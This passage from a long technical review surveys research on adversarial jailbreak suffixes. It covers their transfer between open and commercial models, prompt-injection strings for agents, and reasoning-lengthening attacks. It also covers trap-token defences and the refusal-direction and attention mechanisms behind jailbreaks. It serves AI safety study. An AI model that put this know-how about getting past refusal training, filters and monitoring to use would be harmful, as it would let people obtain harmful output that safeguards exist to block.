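| Saferpaca-7B | general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | examples generated from written guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | imitating ChatGPT's answers | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | imitating larger chat models | 20.4% |

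By this measure, DistilLlama2 is about as safe as Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model it imitates. But the suffix search broke DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna within its first few steps, while on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling it was slow and often failed. DistilLlama2 had learned when to refuse from Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, but had not acquired its resistance to suffixes.

Fine-tuned models were also more vulnerable to suffixes found elsewhere. The researchers collected 63 suffixes from 21 setups and reported, for each target model, the setup that transferred best. Reporting only the best setup inflates positive results, but it also makes near-zero results stronger evidence that the suffixes don't transfer. Even the best setup had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling, whereas transfer to Koala and Saferpaca was high.

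The comparison doesn't isolate preference optimization as the cause. DistilLlama2 was trained on its conversations only once, and they were ordinary conversations, not ones chosen to teach refusal. More or better safety examples might have made it more resistant. Starling is OpenChat-3.5 with preference optimization added, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted the transferred suffixes without it. GPT-3.5 did go through preference optimization, and suffixes from Vicuna still worked on it.

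On fine-tuned models, the suffixes did carry over to new requests. For all four models that Meade and colleagues examined closely, the gain was higher on 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. The suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech and for arguments on controversial topics, which the search had not included. The gain was clearly lower on one set, Q-Harm, but this may be weak evidence about the suffixes, because at least one of the supposedly harmful requests in that set is a question about which country the Dutch live in.

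### Could a weak search explain the zeros?

A fair objection to the results for suffixes from Llama 2 Chat is that a search that fails on its own source model produces nothing to transfer. Meade and colleagues report that many searches on preference-optimized models had found nothing when they stopped after 24 hours. Search failure also makes the results on Llama 2 Chat as a target hard to interpret, because the 13B model's own suffixes gain only 4 points, so a transferred suffix has little room to do worse.

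The objection is weaker for the suffixes from Vicuna. The search succeeds easily on Vicuna, and some of the suffixes worked on MPT and Guanaco, but they did not make attacks more successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or Starling-7B-beta. One could still argue that Vicuna is too easy, because a search that can stop once it breaks Vicuna does not have to find a suffix that would also break a more robust model. Suffixes do differ greatly in strength, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, 2025) traces these differences to the model's internal activations.

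Later work partly supports this. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer search designed for transfer. Suffixes found on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B succeeded on 6%, 10% and 10% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Meade and colleagues had measured zero. The test was easier, since the attack searched for a new suffix for each request and GPT-4o judged the answers instead of Llama Guard. Still, the zero seems partly due to the 2023 search method, though success rates on this model remain low even with a better one.

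Meade and colleagues' claim is compatible with this, since they say that suffixes which transfer to preference-optimized models may exist. They claim that the 2023 method doesn't find them *reliably* (in most runs) and that the suffixes don't transfer *consistently* (to most other models). They add that their searches used more computing power than an average attacker has. That is a good answer to how dangerous the method is, but it doesn't help explain why transfer fails.

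### Why tests on commercial models are hard to read

Meade and colleagues also tried their suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 under the refusal-phrase rule but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put these results in an appendix and drew few conclusions from them, because a company may have patched its model against known suffixes without announcing it. Outsiders also don't know which filters check the model's input and output, or what hidden instructions the model receives before the user's request.

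If a suffix makes a model write harmful answers to 40% of requests and a filter blocks nine in ten of those answers, a tester sees a success rate of 4% and may conclude that the suffix hardly transfers. A failure is harder to interpret than a success because any layer of defense could have caused it, whereas a successful answer got past all of them.

In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), seven earlier attacks succeeded on 4% to 43% of requests to GPT-4.1 but on none to GPT-5. Two versions of a new attack reached 44% and 47% on GPT-4.1 but only 2% and 19% on GPT-5. The paper attributes the low rates on GPT-5 mainly to filters that check an answer after the model has written it. If that's right, the zeros are weak evidence about GPT-5 itself. The comparison included attacks that use a language model to write readable prompts, so the low rates aren't limited to strings of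 odd tokens.

### Transfer to commercial models after 2023

GPT-3.5 has remained a standard target, but published success rates against it vary widely. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a single suffix from Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests. The test included the 25 requests used in the search, which raises the figure, though probably not by much. Du and colleagues measured 2% with suffixes from Vicuna-13B. *SALSA* reports 99% for suffixes from a generator trained on three newer open models, but it uses a generous measure that counts a request as a success if any of 100 tries works. If all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 4.5% per try would produce that figure.

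The choice of search, judge and number of tries can move the measured success rate on one target from almost 0% to almost 100%. A change in GPT-3.5 between tests could also have contributed to the difference.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports suffixes that did better on other models than on their source, Llama 2. They succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama 2, 15.5% to GPT-3.5 and 17% to GPT-4. The paper concludes that the suffixes exploit basic weaknesses that different architectures share. That may be so, but GPT-4 had complied with 8% of harmful requests in 2023 with no suffix, so roughly half of the 17% could be ordinary compliance. Llama 2 may also be the hardest of the three to break.

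Du and colleagues used one judge for several source and target models, so their results can be compared. The table shows attack success rates for suffixes found on undefended open models.

| Target model | From Qwen 2.5 7B | From Llama 3 8B | From Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Vicuna, used in the well-known 2023 attack, is the worst of the three source models here. Gemini is the easiest target for suffixes from Qwen and Llama but the hardest for those from Vicuna, so transfer depends on the pairing of source and target as well as on the target's robustness.

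Transfer to models from the second half of 2025 seems weaker still. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested prompt injection, a related attack that hides an instruction in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. The search for strings that would make the agent carry out the hidden instruction ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The resulting strings succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

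Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Strings made for a single task succeeded on this model 1.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for strings made to work on many tasks. Searching for a universal string apparently removes some of the quirks that tie it to one model, as the early trigger work had suggested.

Weak searches also don't explain the failures outside the Qwen family, because this experiment counts only cases where the string had worked on the source model. However, the strings came from a single small model and the commercial systems may have had filters, so the result doesn't rule out better transfer from a larger or more varied set of source models. Newer commercial models have since replaced the ones tested.

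### Strings that make reasoning models think longer

An attacker may want to raise the cost of running a model rather than get a harmful answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the person running the model pays for every token. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for short strings that make a model keep reasoning about a maths problem. Unlike with the suffixes discussed so far, the model has nothing to refuse, and each string is specific to one problem.

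The source models were two small open models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, trained to imitate the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On school-level maths problems, the strings lengthened the reasoning threefold on the Llama-based model and ninefold on the Qwen-based one. Random strings of the same length never lengthened it by as much as half.

Si and colleagues then gave the strings to four larger models. The table shows the average length of the full output in tokens and how much the strings changed it.

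| Target model | Length without string | Strings from Llama-based model | Strings from Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 456 | +297 | +647 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 385 | +245 | +596 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,269 | −87 | +260 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,149 | −157 | +657 |

The strings from the Qwen-based model more than doubled the output length of both OpenAI models and increased that of the other two by about 20% and 30%. Accuracy changed by at most 4 points, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would miss the attack.

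Si and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains why the Llama-based strings failed on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which they describe as sharing Qwen's tokenizer. Tokenization can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI's models use their own tokenizers and both sets of strings worked best on them. Distillation doesn't explain the pattern either. Both source models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so R1 should have been the easiest target, but it was affected least. A simpler factor may be that R1 and QwQ already use over 1,000 and 1,900 reasoning tokens per problem, compared with 200 to 250 for the OpenAI models, which leaves less room for the strings to lengthen their reasoning.

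The evidence is modest because it rests on 50 problems and the transfer test has no control with random strings, which might also lengthen some of the larger models' answers. But it suggests that refusal training is part of what stops suffixes from working on commercial models. Refusal training doesn't target strings that only prompt a model to think more, and these strings transferred to OpenAI's models from 2024 and early 2025.

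### A defence that breaks transfer

Du and colleagues retrained open models to mislead searches for suffixes. They chose 100 rare tokens as traps and trained a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged. Training made suffixes containing trap tokens look promising to a search while steering the models away from harmful answers. An attacker then either gets stuck on a useless suffix or finds a working one that probably contains trap tokens, which reveal the attack.

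They applied this to Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B. Suffixes found on each original model worked well on that model but never on its retrained version. The two versions share their pretraining, their tokenization and nearly all their weights, so a suffix can evidently depend on small details of a model. The transfer test doesn't include a model retrained only on ordinary instructions, so it can't show whether the traps are needed or any small retraining would have the same effect.

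The zero needs checking, because Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful *and* the suffix contains too few trap tokens to trace. This rule probably doesn't affect the results for suffixes from the original models, since their tests found no traceable tokens in those. But when suffixes were searched for on the retrained models, the attack designed for transfer drew 91 harmful answers from those models, and all 91 counted as failures because the suffixes were traceable.

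Across five attacks, three models and 100 requests, the retrained models gave 124 harmful answers, about 8% of attempts. Leaving out the traceable ones, which makes sense only if someone checks for the traces, brings this down to 1%. The abstract says "below 0.01%", apparently because the table's average of 0.01, a fraction, was reported as a percentage. Without the defence, the average was 53%, so the improvement is large by either measure.

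The defence protects only the retrained model. Suffixes found on the retrained models still worked on commercial ones. Those from Qwen had an average success rate of 10%, the same as before retraining, and those from Llama 3 averaged 11%, down from 15%. On Yi-1.5-9B, another open model, suffixes from the retrained Qwen succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 25% for those from the original Qwen.

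Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows every trap token and avoids them all. This attacker failed on all 25 requests, but they ran the test only on Qwen and only with the 2023 search, which had succeeded on just 28% of requests to the undefended model. Another attack in their comparison had succeeded on 94% of requests to that model, and on 5% even after retraining, so it would have been a harder test.

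## What a transferable suffix does inside a model

The experiments on chat models so far counted how often a suffix worked. On an open model, researchers can also inspect the activations, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer before it produces a word. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) did this for 40,000 suffixes on four open models in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, to find out what distinguishes a suffix that works widely from one that doesn't.

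### A direction for refusal

Their measurements start from a simple calculation. Give a chat model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record its activation at the last token of each, and average within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

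The name comes from earlier experiments on 13 open chat models, in which erasing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Ball and colleagues took all their measurements in the layer where the direction changes a model's behaviour most.

Let $a_i$ be the activation for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activation for the same request followed by suffix $j$. The request's *refusal connectivity* is how strongly it points along the refusal direction, and the suffix's *push* is how much of that it removes:

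$$\text{connectivity}_i = a_i\cdot v \qquad\qquad \text{push}_{ij} = a_i\cdot v - a_{ij}\cdot v$$

A suffix also moves the activation at right angles to $v$. If $a^{\perp}$ is what remains of an activation after subtracting its component along $v$, the *sideways shift* is the distance

$$\text{shift}_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}^{\perp}-a_i^{\perp}\rVert$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with an average of (4, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is then (3, 4). Take a harmful request with the activation (3, 4) and two invented suffixes:

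| Input | Activation | Product with refusal direction | Push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (3, 4) | 25 | | |
| Request with suffix A | (1, 3) | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Request with suffix B | (5, 2.5) | 25 | 0 | 2.5 |

Suffix B moves the activation slightly farther than suffix A, 2.5 units against 2.2, but leaves the refusal signal unchanged. In a real model, an activation has thousands of dimensions, so "sideways" covers every direction but one. Because the measure records only distance, two suffixes that move an activation in opposite directions can get the same score.

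### Ten thousand suffixes per model

The four models were Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, Ball and colleagues ran the 2023 suffix search from 100 random starts, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. Each search used a single request, whereas Zou and colleagues had used many at once. Ball and colleagues then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which made 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. This part of the study concerns universality within one model, although they call it intra-model transfer.

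A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged the answers. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its labels and agreed with 98.65% of them, so the scoring is much more reliable than searching answers for a list of refusal phrases. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and a single suffix sometimes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request used to find it but still work on others.

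They fitted a logistic regression with all three quantities and their pairwise products to see which measurements predict success. It gives each request and each suffix its own baseline, because pairs that share a request or a suffix aren't independent. The quantities are standardized, so each coefficient describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. A coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by 2.9, which would raise a 1% chance to 2.8%. A coefficient of 3.61 multiplies the odds by 37, which would raise a 1% chance to 27%.

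| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation these measures explain | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push raises the chance of success on all four models and is the largest factor on every one except Vicuna.

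The negative sign of refusal connectivity makes sense if success depends on where the activation ends up along the refusal direction. That position is the connectivity minus the push, so a regression that contains both should give them opposite signs. On its own, connectivity had no significant effect on any model except Vicuna. That would happen if a strong suffix moved every request to roughly the same place. For example, if one request starts at 25 and another at 20, and both end at 15, their pushes are 10 and 5 but they should be equally easy to break. Ball and colleagues did not test this interpretation directly.

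Vicuna is probably an exception because it answers some harmful requests without any suffix. The regression covers 990,000 pairs, so it must include all 100 requests. When Vicuna would have answered a request anyway, the "success" doesn't depend on the suffix, and low refusal connectivity naturally predicts it.

The figures for Llama 3.2 are the least certain. In a side experiment with 20 requests, ordinary suffixes succeeded on only about 1.4% of pairs. The judge disagreed with the human checker on 1.35% of labels. If even half of those errors were harmless answers marked as harmful, they would make up a good part of the apparent successes. This noise could be one reason the measurements explain so little on this model.

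### The sideways shift and the meaning of requests

When the regression includes only the sideways shift, a larger shift is associated with more success on all four models, with a coefficient as high as 2.54 on Llama 2. When the push is added, the effect of the sideways shift shrinks on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and turns slightly negative on Llama 2 and Vicuna. This is probably because suffixes that disturb the activations a lot tend to do so in every direction, so the coefficient for the sideways shift includes the effect of the push when the push is left out.

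Some of the sideways shift may also be movement away from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B for 11 kinds of request, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, a suffix that moves an activation 2 units against one direction moves it only 1 unit against the other and 1.7 units sideways to it. Measuring only along the second direction would then miss most of the effect.

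In practice, though, the directions have similar effects. When Joad and colleagues added any one of them to a model's activations, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the safety-related direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests it ought to decline for other reasons. Ball and colleagues used only harmful requests, so one direction is a reasonable first approximation for their purpose.

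They also tested whether a suffix found on one request works best on requests with a similar meaning, measuring similarity with both the model's own activations and a separate sentence-embedding model. Similar requests did share suffixes slightly more often, though with 990,000 pairs even a tiny effect is statistically significant. But similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success on any model, and practically none on Vicuna. A suffix doesn't seem to depend much on the topic of the request it was optimized for.

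### From correlation to cause

These regressions show correlations, and the link between push and success partly follows from how the push is measured. The measurement is taken at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, along a direction chosen because it controls refusal. A suffix that makes a model comply should lower the value measured there, whatever its mechanism.

In one of two kinds of intervention, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna reword the harmful requests. Rewordings with higher refusal connectivity were harder to break, but the correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in attack success rate was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which corresponds to about 1% and 3% of the variation.

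In the other intervention, they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger sideways shift. The best of six versions favouring the push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, but two of the six did worse than the ordinary search. The best version favouring the sideways shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, but half of the versions did worse, and each was tested on only 2,000 pairs. Reporting the best of six versions overstates both gains. The interventions agree in direction with the regressions, but the effects are modest and cover only one or two small models.

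Stronger causal evidence comes from a study of attention heads, the parallel units through which a model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each head contributes to the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. They compared requests the models refused with versions of the same requests that succeeded with suffixes or several other kinds of jailbreak. About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first few layers, contributed much less under attack.

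Yin and colleagues suppressed the refusal signal in eight of these heads, with no attack in the prompt. Llama 3 went from answering almost none of the harmful requests to answering 95%, and Llama 2 to 82%. Suppressing randomly chosen heads raised the rates to only 4% and 10%, respectively. So losing part of the refusal signal is enough to make a model comply, though Yin and colleagues add that real attacks may also work in other ways.

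They found a second group of heads, 17 in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, that kept signalling refusal during successful attacks and responded more strongly to the attack text. The middle layers of the attacked models therefore still carried a refusal signal. A single number for the push averages over these opposing effects.

The refusal direction also mixes the harmfulness of a request with the model's upcoming refusal, which a model may represent separately. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it can pick up either. According to the review of earlier research in *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

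The refusal and harmfulness signals don't always move together. *HARC* (2026) compares three types of jailbreak that don't use optimized suffixes. DAN, a role-play prompt, lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack lowers both. PAIR, in which another language model writes the prompts, reverses the harmfulness signal but raises the refusal signal. So not every jailbreak needs a large push away from refusal, even if suffixes typically produce one.

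### Suffixes that cross from Llama to Qwen

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 combinations of suffix and request in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked on Qwen far more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Transfer between older classifiers, such as ALBERT and BERT, was also stronger in one direction.

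| | Llama 3.2 → Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Sideways shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Share of variation explained | 35% | 4% |

For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the factors have the same signs as within Qwen, though the push has less than half the effect. In the other direction, none of the factors is significant. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successful attacks, which leaves almost no variation for the regression to explain, so the negative coefficient for the push in that direction is not evidence against their account.

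As with ALBERT, the search may have found stronger suffixes because its source model was harder to break. Qwen may also be easy to break with suffixes from any source. A base transfer rate would help separate these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report one. Even Llama 3.2's own suffixes seldom worked on other requests, so a rate near zero for Qwen's suffixes is only a small drop.

The measurements for this regression seem to come from the target model, because Ball and colleagues closely compare the result with Qwen's own pattern. If so, the regression shows that a suffix from Llama 3.2 tends to succeed on Qwen when it pushes *Qwen* away from refusal. It doesn't show whether a suffix's push on Llama 3.2 predicts its push on Qwen, a relationship that would explain transfer.

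### Suffixes that capture attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) examines why some suffixes from the same 2023 search work on many more requests than others. It looks at the last few tokens before the reply begins, where attention gathers information from the rest of the prompt. Its dominance score measures how much of that information comes from the suffix.

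The more universal suffixes tended to have higher scores. Blocking the flow of attention from the suffix to the last tokens largely disabled the attack, so this flow is part of why the attack works.

If the start of the reply draws mainly on the suffix, the same suffix can work after almost any request, which would explain why the meaning of the request matters so little. This reliance on the suffix would also fit the pattern in which a strong suffix brings different requests to a similar point along the refusal direction.

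Universality in this study again means success across requests within one model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a related quantity across models in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They estimated the relative importance of each part of a prompt by removing tokens and recording how much the model's guess about the user's intent changed. In their worked example, they took a suffix from Llama 2 7B Chat and applied it to the larger Llama 2 13B Chat.

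| Share of importance | Source (7B) | Target (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| The two most telling words, request alone | 58% | 58% |
| The same two words, with suffix | 15% | 26% |
| The suffix | 63% | 35% |

The attack worked on the source model but failed on the target. Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix had overfitted to the source model and could no longer distract the target from the two harmful words. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the source model from 63% to 40%, which supports the idea that it depended on details of that model. But this is a single request, and the suffix still more than halved the weight of the harmful words on the target. The explanation needs a threshold somewhere between 15% and 26%, which one example can't establish. The measure is also meant to capture something similar to attention, but it isn't attention itself.

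### Two accounts of one mechanism?

The two accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. A suffix would influence the start of the reply through attention, and its effect there would be to push the model away from refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the connection to refusal directions as an open question.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, provides the most direct evidence for a connection. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than its content seems to warrant, as punctuation marks often do. Suffix tokens tend to become sinks. Weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it raised success by up to 276%, both in relative terms. The sinks' contributions lie along the refusal direction and add up over the layers, gradually reducing the model's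 alignment with refusal.

Yin and colleagues' results for individual heads support the same conclusion. They split each head's refusal signal into the part that came from the original request and the part that came from the words added by the attack. The request had about the same effect on the heads that an attack suppresses as on those that resist it. The added words lowered the signal by about 1.5 standard deviations in the suppressed heads and raised it by about as much in the resistant ones.

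Capturing attention can't be sufficient by itself, because the resistant heads signal refusal more strongly in response to the attack text. The suffix's effect through the heads that attend to it must also matter. One could separate the two by comparing suffixes that have equal dominance scores but different effects through those heads, or by testing harmless strings that attract as much attention.

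Neither account has been thoroughly tested across models. The evidence for the push comes from one pair of models, and only one direction of transfer had enough successes to analyse. The attention studies found similar patterns in several models, but they examined each model separately, so they don't show that the same suffix captures attention in two models. A better test would score many suffixes for push and dominance on the source model only, then check whether those scores predict success on several target models.

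Even a positive result would not fully explain transfer. Each model has its own refusal direction in its own coordinates, so a string that lowers refusal in one model need not lower it in another. For the string to transfer, the models would have to respond to the same tokens in similar ways, perhaps because their representations are similar overall.

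## Whether similar models share the same weaknesses

If strings transfer because models represent text similarly, models with similar representations should be vulnerable to the same attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested this on 20 open chat models (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen) with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These form 380 ordered pairs of source and target models.

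The study used 10,329 adversarial prompts, made up of 313 harmful requests in 33 forms each. Every model answered every prompt ten times, because a chat model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Another language model scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores.

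People designed most of the 33 forms by hand, including role-play, persuasive rewording, ciphers and rules about the style of the answer. Only two add an optimized suffix, so the study provides limited evidence about universal triggers. A persona written in English may work on two models simply because both follow English instructions, without anyone searching for it on either one.

### Counting shared neighbours

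Two models store the same word at unrelated coordinates, as the failure of soft prompts showed, so comparing activations number by number is no use. Angell and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the others whose activations lay closest to it. If $E_A$ is the set of all links from a prompt to its neighbours in model $A$, the similarity of two models is

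$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A\cup E_B|}$$

Suppose a prompt has neighbours a, b and c in one model and b, c and d in the other. The models share two of the four distinct links, so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. If a second prompt has the same three neighbours in both models, the similarity pooled over both prompts is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Two models that agree on two thirds of their neighbours score only 0.5 on this scale. With ten neighbours per prompt, two unrelated lists would score about 0.0005. Among the 20 models, pairs rarely scored above 0.5.

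Using harmless prompts is a sensible choice. If the prompts were harmful, two models could look alike just because both refuse them.

### What the transfer score measures

Angell and colleagues measured transfer with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that breaks the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source gives no information about whether a prompt breaks the target, and 1 means that every prompt that breaks the target was stronger on the source than every prompt that doesn't.

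| Prompt | Strength on source | Breaks the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | no |

This invented example has four pairs of one "yes" and one "no". The source ranks three of them correctly and reverses prompts 3 and 2, so the AUROC is 0.75. The attack success rate on the target is 50%.

The AUROC can be high even when the success rate is very low. If only five of the 10,329 prompts break a robust target, and those five are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 and the success rate is 0.05%. A high AUROC therefore means that the two models are weak in the same places, but it doesn't measure how weak the target is. Although this makes it a poor measure of danger, it suits the question here because it largely removes the effect of easy targets, which the base transfer rate was meant to correct for.

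No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer. Triggers transferred well between some dissimilar models and little between others. Similarity therefore seems enough to produce shared weaknesses, but dissimilar models can share them too.

Transfer also depends on the prompt. Prompts that were stronger against the source model were more likely to break the target model, and role-play prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks use what models have in common, while ciphers rely on quirks of one model. But ciphers may transfer less simply because the target model has to be able to decode them. A model with half a billion parameters probably can't, whatever its representations look like.

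### Relatives are alike in many ways

This correlation is hard to interpret because similar models tend to come from the same family, as in 57 of the 190 pairs. For example, the company that made Gemma 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B probably used much of the same data and similar refusal training for both. Similar representations might cause the shared weaknesses, or shared training might cause both.

*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that shared data and shared representations are two stages of one explanation. It reports that overlap in training data and in tasks makes models more similar, and that this similarity goes with greater vulnerability to transferred attacks. The later version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, is more cautious and says that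 overlap is "positively associated" with similarity in many of its settings.

The best data on optimized suffixes come from Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*. They searched for suffixes on 20 open models, one suffix per request, and tried them on the other models. To measure similarity they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from a table, for each model, of how alike its activations are for every pair of prompts. With $K_1$ and $K_2$ as the two tables after centring,

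$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_1)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

This works like a cosine between the tables. It is 1 when the models have the same pattern of similarities between prompts, and it doesn't depend on the models' coordinates.

Within model families, suffix transfer increased with CKA similarity, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share fewer successful suffixes. Three other similarity measures also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them.

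The negative figure probably reflects how easy each model is to break. Models built on Mistral have representations unlike those of the Llama family, Qwen or Yi, yet suffixes from any source model break them easily. NeuralChat, one of these Mistral-based models, complied with 60% to 82% of requests, depending on the source. Llama 3 8B resembles Qwen much more closely but complied with at most 5%. These are raw success rates, so the target's own weakness outweighs any effect of similarity.

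The same thing could inflate the positive correlation of +0.91. Of the 26 within-family pairs, 15 are in the Mistral family, where CKA is about 1.00 throughout. If those 15 ranked above the other 11 on both similarity and success, the correlation would be about 0.73 even with no relation inside either group. The +0.91 also leaves out Hermes-2, a Mistral relative. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation falls to +0.78, and the same arithmetic gives 0.68.

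Wertheizer and colleagues excluded Hermes-2 because its transfer is lopsided. Its suffixes worked on Zephyr, another Mistral relative, 58% of the time, while Zephyr's worked on Hermes-2 only 11% of the time. This is a weak reason to leave the model out. Similarity is the same in both directions, so a case like this is evidence that similarity alone can't explain transfer.

Their results with Mistral 7B as the target are even less kind to the idea:

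| Where the suffixes came from | Average success on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B itself | 77% |
| Six close relatives | 36% |
| Thirteen other models | 34% |

Suffixes from models with almost the same representations worked barely better than suffixes from dissimilar models. Perhaps Mistral complies when almost any text is added to the end of a request. In a separate test, suffixes moved from one request to an unrelated one worked 51% of the time, and poorly optimized suffixes did about as well as well-optimized ones. Wertheizer and colleagues take this as a sign that all the suffixes exploit one shared direction. Testing random strings would help distinguish between these two explanations.

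They then tried to prevent transfer by making models less alike. They retrained five models to represent harmful requests differently from another model, and the success rate of transferred suffixes on Mistral fell from about 36% to 1%. This doesn't show that dissimilarity caused the drop, because the training had other aims too, including pushing the activations for harmful requests towards refusal. When they removed the part of the training that drove the models apart, the model stayed closer to the other model (a CKA of 0.58 on harmful requests, against 0.28 with the full training), yet transfer fell to 0%. That version also refused many more borderline harmless requests.

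### Making two models more alike

In a cleaner test, Angell and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to harmless requests. The student never saw the teacher's answers to harmful requests. To keep the student's safeguards in place, they also trained it on its own refusals.

Imitation raised similarity in three pairs of models. With a large Gemma 2 model as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. If both models have equally many neighbours per prompt, the share they have in common rose from about 44% to 59%. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Similarity hardly changed when Llama 3 8B was the teacher and a 3B model from the same family was the student, presumably because the two were already about as close as their sizes allow.

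Transfer rose in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues measured it here by the average score on the teacher of prompts that were strong on the student, which is closer to a success rate. This average rose for the ready-made jailbreaks, however strictly the team defined "strong". Suffixes found on the student after imitation also worked better on the teacher than suffixes found on the same student before imitation.

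This is the best evidence so far for the 2023 conjecture that suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. The design avoids much of what made the Vicuna result hard to interpret. The teacher is the target and never changes, so the rise in transfer can't come from an easier target. The student is the same model before and after distillation, so differences in developer or base model can't explain the rise either.

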